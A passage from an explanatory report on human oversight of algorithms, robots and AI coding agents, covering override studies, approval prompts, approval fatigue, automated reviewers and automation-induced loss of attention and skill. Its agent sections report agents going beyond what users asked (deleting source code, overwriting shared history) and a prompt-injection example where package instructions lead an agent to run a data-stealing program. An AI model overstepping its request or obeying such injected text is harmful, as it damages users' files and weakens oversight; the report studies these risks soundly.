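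Blocking every override would also discard the good ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested a more selective approach at the online retailer Zalando, in an experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries. An algorithm predicted which of the staff's price changes would do relatively badly, and the researchers blocked some of those, which improved results on average. The experiment left out the price changes that the algorithm expected to do well, so it doesn't show that the staff were bad at pricing in general.

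Selectively blocking overrides can be better than blocking all or none of them. Suppose managers make 100 overrides, of which 30 gain €50 each and 70 lose €30 each.

| Policy | Good overrides that take effect | Bad overrides that take effect | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 30 | 70 | −€600 |
| Block all | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| Block those that look bad | 20 | 20 | +€400 |

The filter in the last row blocks a third of the good overrides and lets through two-sevenths of the bad ones, but it still makes the managers' discretion profitable.

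It can also be better to leave a decision entirely to people. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes a field experiment on scheduling at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Analysts were randomly assigned to receive their lists of cases from either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases they finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. Some cases, also chosen at random, came with a suggested completion date, which left the analysts in charge of their work and raised timely completion by about 4 points. A production planner who knows which worker is good at which job may have a similar advantage over scheduling software, though the experiment did not take place in a factory.

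### Changing the algorithm to anticipate overrides

If workers keep overriding the same kind of recommendation, a company can change it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, tried this in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Packers there departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box, which took more time and material.

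Sun and colleagues found two types of override. In "information deviations", the packer knows something that the software doesn't and has a better solution. In "complexity deviations", the packer is unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. For example, the software might have found the only way to fit seven items into a small box, but a packer with a queue of orders might give up after two attempts.

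The researchers trained a model to predict which packages the packers were likely to move to a larger box, and a new algorithm adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one.

| Packages that the model singled out | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to a larger box | 29.5% | 23.8% |
| Average packing time | 100 | 95.5 |

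In 1,000 of these packages, the new algorithm prevented about 57 switches and saved as much time as it took to pack 45 packages under the old algorithm. If all of the saving came from the prevented switches, each switch would have to waste about 80% of a normal packing time (45 ÷ 57). That seems high, so the new instructions probably also saved time on packages that packers would otherwise have struggled to fit into the smaller box.

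The gain may require more cardboard. Packers had followed the old instructions about 70% of the time even for the packages that the model singled out. If the new algorithm recommended a larger box for all of these packages, most would get a bigger box than they strictly needed.

This remedy suits overrides that are predictable and happen because the recommendation is hard to carry out. It would have been a mistake at Zara, because an algorithm trained to predict the managers' price cuts and recommend them in advance would have reduced overrides only by copying the old rule of thumb. For information deviations, it is better to give the system the missing information. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several studies in which researchers improved an algorithm after learning why users departed from its recommendations.

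### Showing workers where the system looked

A company can also leave the recommendation unchanged and give the worker a way to check it, such as the heatmap Senoner and colleagues used in the Siemens experiment.

An inspector who sees only a score of 40 has to search the whole circuit board for a defect. If she doesn't find one in ten seconds, she can't tell whether the model is wrong or she missed something. With a heatmap, she can look at the coloured spot and see whether it is a damaged part or a speck of dust.

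The heatmap helped mainly by preventing bad overrides, because the model made few errors for the workers to fix.

As the World Economic Forum (2023) reports, experts with explainable AI outperformed the AI in the experiment, but only slightly, and almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. A factory that could let the model decide alone would have to consider whether saving two sound boards in 200 justifies an inspector's wages.

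Heatmaps often help less than this. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that they can improve people's performance but quite commonly have no effect or even do harm. Benefits were less common when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI. Finding a defect is a task about the image, so the Siemens result is better than the review would suggest.

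A heatmap can do harm by marking the wrong place. If it highlights a harmless scratch and the crack is elsewhere, an inspector may examine the scratch and move on. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* tested highlights in a simulated chocolate factory, where participants looked for faulty bars and always knew the AI's verdict. The experiments examined how the value of highlights depends on the accuracy of both the verdict and the highlight. A factory should therefore check how often its heatmaps mark the actual defect, because a model's overall accuracy does not measure this.

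Heatmaps are most likely to help when a defect is visible, sits in one place and takes only seconds to check. A price recommendation has no visible defect to highlight. Zara's comparison with last year's score made the software's goal easier to understand, but a manager couldn't use it to tell whether a particular price was wrong.

### Robots on the line

When a robot does the physical work, a person often has to deal with its failures. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid robot running the model worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts into trays, in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time in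 what the company calls a pilot.

Infobae doesn't specify whether a success means placing one bracket or a whole tray, or how fast the robot works. If it means one bracket and the robot handles 120 an hour, it would fail 4.8 times an hour, or about once every 12 minutes. If a person needs two minutes to deal with each failure, the success rate determines how many robots she can cover.

| Success rate per bracket | Failures per robot per hour | Human minutes per robot per hour | Most robots one person can cover |
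|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4.8 | 9.6 | 6 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 250 |

The real limits would be lower, because failures happen at irregular intervals and robots would have to wait for her. But the table shows why the last few percentage points matter. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the remaining 4% gap to be difficult to close.

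The number of corrections also depends on whether the 96% success rate is per bracket or per tray. If each tray holds ten brackets and failures are independent, a 96% rate per bracket means that only about 66% of trays are entirely correct (0.96¹⁰). At 12 trays an hour, a person would have to correct about four trays an hour. If the rate is per tray, they would have to correct only about one every two hours.

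These figures hold only if someone notices every failure. A dropped bracket is easy to spot, and Infobae reports that the robot corrected gaps by itself. A wrong bracket in the right slot may go unnoticed until a worker tries to fit it to a car, so the factory also needs to check trays that the robot appears to have completed.

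## Approving the actions of an AI agent

Some of an AI agent's actions are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or emailing a customer, so many agents stop and ask a person for approval first. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found an approval step in 15 of the 21 deployed agent systems they analysed. Most of the evidence on how well approval works comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer.

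### What happens at a prompt

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to remove the old build files from a project and recompile it. The agent consists of a language model, which chooses each action, and a program called a harness, which carries it out.

1. The model writes a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system what to do. Here it is `make clean && make`, which runs the project's own clean-up steps and then rebuilds it.
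2. The harness compares the command with its rules. Some commands run without a question, some never run, and the rest need approval.
3. If the command needs approval, the harness pauses and shows it to her.
4. She approves it, rejects it, or approves it and tells the harness not to ask again about commands of that kind.
5. If she approves, the command runs and the model receives the output. If she rejects it, the model receives the refusal and can look for another way.

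The cycle then repeats, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. She is in the loop for the commands that reach step 3, but for those that run without an approval request, she is on the loop only if she is watching.

The "don't ask again" option can permit more than it seems to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, shown when a user wanted to replace one word in one file. The prompt offered a rule that covered `sed -i`, a command that can also edit other files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python code, which in practice means almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions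 started with the prompts switched off altogether.

### What she would have to know

The approval prompt shows the programmer a command, but the harm depends on what the command does in her project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`. The clean-up step deletes only the build folder in one project, but it deletes the source code and version history in the other. The two prompts are identical because the clean-up instructions are in a separate file that the prompt does not show.

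To judge the command, she would need to know what it and any script it starts will do in this project, and whether she has a copy of the files they change. She could open the clean-up file to find out. But in a session with 200 prompts, spending a minute checking each one would take more than three hours, which may well be more time than the agent saves her. She would also need to decide whether the effects fall within what she asked for. She knows this part best, because it depends on her task, and deleting the same files could be right in a different one.

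A command can also start code that nobody on the project wrote. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling a program, on a project that relies on a malicious package. The package reads the user's login key while the program compiles, and the approval prompt gives no sign of this. The researchers collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the cases, and users who had approved everything in advance contributed to 80. People tend to report dramatic cases, so these counts don't measure how often either problem occurs.

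Programmers use rules of thumb to decide which requests to approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant a request if it only read files, and 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These habits are sensible, but they would not help with `cargo build`, which looks harmless. Reading files can also do permanent damage, because nobody can take back a leaked password.

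### From reading to clicking

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval requests as their number grows. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably understated their own inattention. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

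Usage data point the same way but are hard to interpret. Claude Code's users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, and 97% according to Anthropic in August. Users may have approved so many because they weren't reading, or because few of the commands were dangerous. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Researchers can only tell whether users are paying attention by showing them a command they ought to refuse.

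Knowing the risks does not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness is unlikely to cause carelessness. Developers who approve actions freely may instead run into more problems. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warnings or training would fix approval fatigue.

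### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. The reviewer, a language model, compares a proposed action with the user's request and blocks the action if it looks destructive or goes too far beyond that request.

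To justify the change, Anthropic published an experiment that compared the reviewer with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if approved.

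The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer alone stopped 800 and people alone stopped 6, which means that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
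| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company used both the person and the automated reviewer, and blocked every command that either one objected to, it would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is 6 more than the automated reviewer would stop alone, an increase of about half a percentage point.

A second reviewer raises the catch rate by the share of dangerous commands that the first reviewer misses, multiplied by the share of those misses that the second reviewer catches. Here that is 11.0% × 5.2%, or about 0.6 percentage points. Even a perfect person could have added only 11 points, and these testers added much less because they caught so few of the misses. Someone who caught 80% of the 116 dangerous commands that the first reviewer allowed would have raised the joint catch rate to about 98%.

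The testers also did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed, which is where the company would need them. They stopped only 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands it caught. A likely reason for these correlated errors is that some commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue so far, although testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

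### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users accept automated review, so an independent replication would be useful. The testers had nothing to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and a programmer protecting a year of her own work might do much better. In other respects the task should have been easier than normal use, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which real mistakes often are not.

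A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch 100%. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated reviewer stopped ordinary commands in this experiment.

The programmer Simon Willison believes that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and asks for more independent confirmation. He is mainly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, the instructions for a software package might tell the agent to fetch "model files" with a program that actually steals data. He doubts that any version of the reviewer could stop this. As with `make clean`, the difficulty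 is that the command looks ordinary.

An earlier test suggests that the reviewer does worse on realistic mistakes. In March 2026, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. If she read the approval prompt, she would know at once that she hadn't meant that.

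People had caught some of those 52 actions themselves, since the collection included actions that employees had refused. Anthropic wrote at the time that the reviewer was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It has since strengthened the reviewer, but in August it still advised users to do their own review of high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on).

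Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers people's own projects. But users chose their approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

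Outside programming, people have done far better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to approve each action one at a time blocked 59.6% of those seven and only about 6% of the actions that the task required.

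The two catch rates are not directly comparable. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language, more than a third of which described something the user had not requested. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many ordinary ones, in technical notation. A user might also welcome some of Yan's overreaching actions. Of the participants who were asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. People can evidently use an approval step if they are asked a few questions they understand.

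### Rare dangers and false alarms

Because most of what an agent does is harmless, even an accurate reviewer can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and an automated reviewer catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would flag about 9 dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones.

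| | Dangerous actions | Sound actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Allowed | 1 | 9,950 | 9,951 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Fewer than one in five of the stopped actions is dangerous. If only one of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the share would fall to about one in 45. The example is only a rough guide because the two rates come from different tests. The 89% is from the experiment with testers, and the 0.4% is from the March test, in which an earlier version of the reviewer judged 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. The reviewer would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions at the 17% miss rate that Anthropic found on real overreaching actions.

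This is still much better than asking a person to approve every action. A person with the testers' catch rate would read 10,000 prompts and stop one or two of the dangerous actions. If she saw only the 49 actions that the reviewer had stopped, she would have time to look into each, and she would find a real problem often enough to keep looking. But she could release a dangerous action that the reviewer had stopped, and she would never see the one that it allowed.

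Yan's experiment shows that people may approve an AI agent's actions even when those actions go too far. In one version, a model decided which of 18 actions to refer to the participants. It referred 10, including all seven that went too far, but participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not lead participants to stop more of the actions that went too far.

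A stopped action usually goes back to the agent. Claude Code's agent receives the refusal and tries a safer approach, and the harness returns to asking the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore typically leads to a retry instead of an interruption. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports a similar experience with its own automated reviewer, which blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. About 7% of conversations that use the reviewer are interrupted at least once.

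### Plans, rules and single actions

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. One explanation is that a plan is easier to judge because it is in ordinary language and arrives while the user is thinking about the task. Rejecting it also causes little disruption because the work has not started.

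This is a good reason to do some of the review at the planning stage. But users reject plans because they prefer a different approach or remember something they forgot to mention, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch dangerous plans, and nobody has measured how many they approve.

Plan review suits the problems that users notice most often. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command. A plan could reveal either of the first two problems before the agent did any work. It would not help with the two projects that shared a command, because the plan would be "clean up and recompile" in both. Approving a plan also can't ensure that the agent changes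 only what the user requested, and 51% of the developers had intervened because an agent changed more than that.

Users can also set standing rules before the agent starts. In Yan's experiment, some participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent later asked for approval, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. This group stopped about 40% of all the overreach, compared with about 60% for those who were asked to approve every action.

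The experiment compared whole designs, so it doesn't show why the protection was weaker. People may relax after writing rules because they believe the rules protect them. Participants reported feeling about equally in control in every version, so a company could not discover the weaker protection by asking users whether they feel in control.

Reviewing the finished work doesn't replace approval either. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could be due to chance. Careful code review would not reveal that an agent had copied a password or deleted a file outside the project, because neither has to leave a trace in the code.

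Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets a person review the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so she can see which files a command changed or deleted and still undo the changes. The agent sees the effects too, and in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, it noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area for the user to reject. The file system would solve the `make clean` problem, since the deleted source code would appear in the list of changes. It can't reverse a leak, so it still asks before an agent opens sensitive files.

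Asking a reviewer for approval less often can be safer if the reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. More dangerous actions got through when the system asked about every action than when it asked about fewer. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so its result is not independent evidence that people behave this way, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that the assumption is reasonable. A company could save its prompts for irreversible actions that a plan would not reveal.

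### How supervision changes with experience

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
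| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, when it asks something or when the user interrupts. For automatic approval, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. For interruptions, newer users had completed around 10.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Newer users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, they move from being in the loop to on the loop. The company concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily improving safety.

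The experiment with testers supports that conclusion for routine approval. It doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better, and the February data can't show it either, because they don't include the share of dangerous actions that people caught. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither is the same as stopping a dangerous action. People also have to interrupt in time, and a command that deletes a folder may finish in less than a second.

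The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. They also approve fewer of the agent's steps themselves, which gives it more chances to go wrong. The figures for automatic approval cover people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

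Since the default changed, new users of Claude Code start on the loop instead of approving each action. Judging by the February data, users previously seem to have made that shift only after some practice. If approving commands one at a time taught users what agents tend to get wrong, new users now have to learn it another way.

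## Loss of attention, skill and readiness to take over

A person on the loop can prevent harm only if she notices that something is wrong, understands what the system is doing, and can still do the work herself. Automation can weaken all three abilities, but at different speeds. Attention can fall within minutes or hours when faults are rare, though a break may restore it. People often don't know what state the system is in when control suddenly returns to them. Skill fades over months without practice, and a break won't restore it.

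### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how these problems follow from the way engineers automate industrial plants. The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate.
2. The main tasks left are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
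3. Watching is difficult because people cannot stay attentive for long to a display on which almost nothing happens.
4. Taking over requires skill and up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Operators used to get both from running it, which the automation now does.
5. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. They then need more skill than usual, but they have less.

More reliable automation can make the last two steps worse. If a plant's automation fails once every 600 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year deals with three failures a year. If the automation becomes ten times as reliable, she deals with one about every three years. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

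Bainbridge also argued that checking a computer's decisions can be impossible. A company installs the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it decides correctly. The operator can't repeat its calculations in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This argument is too strong for AI systems whose answers are easier to check than to produce. The Siemens inspectors with heatmaps, for example, could look at a coloured spot and see whether it was damage or dust. The argument applies better to an agent that has read 50 files before choosing an action, since its user would have to read them too.

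### Attention

A common rule of thumb is that people can watch for rare events for about half an hour. Bainbridge took it from experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, and concluded that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for much longer. Engineers call this drop in performance vigilance decline.

An alarm can monitor the plant instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Plants have also tried making operators write down readings at regular intervals. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

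Boredom is only part of the problem. The National Academies point out that organisations often automate a task so that people can do other work, which then takes their attention. A clearer display of what the system is doing helps only once people look at it. Approval prompts force them to look, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment still stopped fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

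A fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 is a well-documented case of a driver who stopped supervising his car. He was using Tesla's Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and held a set speed. The manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes the trip in detail:

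| | |
|---|---|
| Length of the trip | 41 minutes |
| Time with Autopilot on | 37 minutes |
| Time with hands detected on the wheel while Autopilot was on | 25 seconds |
| Occasions on which the car detected his hands | 7 |
| Written warnings to hold the wheel | 7 |
| Warnings that progressed to a chime | 6 |

The car therefore detected his hands on the wheel for about 1% of the time Autopilot was on. The equal numbers of warnings and touches suggest that he held the wheel mostly when the car warned him.

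An oncoming truck then turned left across the road, and the car hit its trailer at 74 miles per hour. The driver's last action, 1 minute and 51 seconds earlier, had been to raise the set speed to 74. At that speed, a car travels about 3.7 kilometres in that time. The driver did not brake, and the car's systems never detected the truck, so they neither braked nor warned him.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the inattention of the car driver, who relied too much on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. Above 45 miles per hour, the first warning came only after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel.

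Tesla later shortened these intervals and disabled the steering function for up to an hour after three warnings. But a driver on an empty main road could still go two minutes without a warning, which is about 2.5 miles at 74 miles per hour. The sensor also measures force on the wheel, which is a poor substitute for attention because a driver can watch the road with her hands in her lap or hold the wheel while daydreaming. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which draws on several crashes, concludes that monitoring the steering wheel is an inadequate way to keep drivers engaged.

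Monitoring can also fail in less than half an hour. The operator of an Uber test vehicle had been operating it for only about 19 minutes when the vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### Awareness of the system's state

A person can be alert and still not know enough to take over. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Besides knowing the current readings, they had to work out what was likely to happen next and what they would do about it. An operator who has to take over from automation immediately has no time for this, so she acts on very little information.

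Automation can also hide a fault as it develops. For example, a controller may keep the level steady in a tank that has a slow leak. As the leak grows, the controller opens the inlet valve further, and the display continues to show a normal level. The level starts to fall only once the valve is fully open, so the operator may learn of the leak days after it started. If she had been adjusting the valve herself, she would probably have noticed that the tank needed more and more liquid.

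People who supervise automation are less able to take over when it fails than people who have been doing the task themselves. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations or decisions in a specialised field, and varied how much control participants kept. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

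Participants with less awareness of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that participants who only had to follow the expert system's work understood less of the situation than those who had to work it out themselves.

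This suggests leaving people some of the work even when a machine could do all of it. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that few studies have systematically tested whether a medium degree of automation prevents the problem, and that their results are somewhat mixed.

### Mode confusion

In mode confusion, an operator is wrong about what the system is doing. A typical cause is a control that does different things in different modes.

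Slides by SA Technologies give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At an assumed approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses only about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as the crew expected.

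Mode confusion can also last for hours. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 after its satellite receiver lost the signal and began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot steered by the estimate, and the crew did not notice for more than a day. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the grounding, argues that automation creates new ways to make errors and delays both their consequences and the chances to detect them.

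AI agents have modes too. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent not to ask again about a certain kind of command, and later forgets doing so. The agent now runs those commands without asking. When it works for an hour without a prompt, she may conclude that it has run none of them, and not realize that she is on the loop for commands she thinks still need her approval.

### The time a handover takes

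A handover succeeds only if the person has time to understand the situation and act before harm occurs. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) and alerts its driver to take over because of an obstacle ahead. If she needs 6 seconds to regain control, the car travels 180 metres before she starts braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it then needs another 64 metres to stop (30² ÷ (2 × 7)). To stop in time, the car would have to alert her at least 244 metres before the obstacle.

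If the car's sensors recognise the obstacle only 150 metres away, the car reaches it in 5 seconds, too soon for a driver who needs 6 seconds to take over. But the car can brake to a stop by itself in less than half that distance, so for a hazard like this it should brake first and involve the driver afterwards. The 6 seconds are only an illustration, and a driver who has been reading her email may need longer. In the Williston crash, the car never handed over control because it did not recognise that it needed to.

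Bainbridge drew a similar distinction for industrial plants. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, she can shut it down by hand. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable, and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

Unlike cars and aircraft, many AI agents can stop and wait. A programmer can take an hour to understand what her coding agent has done before she continues the work. This helps only if the agent stops before doing harm, and it doesn't help with agents that respond to events such as cyberattacks as they happen.

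### Skill

Bainbridge distinguished two kinds of skill that operators lose. The first is manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. An operator who is out of practice may also overshoot, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own corrections. The second skill is knowledge of how the plant behaves, which is harder to recall when rarely used.

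The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software was on only some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

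| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). That would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

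The study is observational, because nobody randomly assigned endoscopists to work with AI or without it for those months. The fall could have other causes:

- **Different patients.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had needed a colonoscopy.
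- **Regression to the mean.** An unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, at 12.1 points.
- **Time of year or other trends.** *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and changes over time to the list. Budzyń's was the only study in which the review found direct evidence of deskilling.

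The detection rate with AI on was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced, although AI usually helps endoscopists find more adenomas. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives some support to the first explanation, because we would expect a lower rate if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a problem of attention or habit, which might go away much faster than a loss of skill.

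A Norwegian study is consistent with a temporary effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured how often an endoscopist found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

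| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the researchers measured unassisted work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. A loss of focus could therefore have shown up in the Polish results but disappeared in Norway before the measurements.

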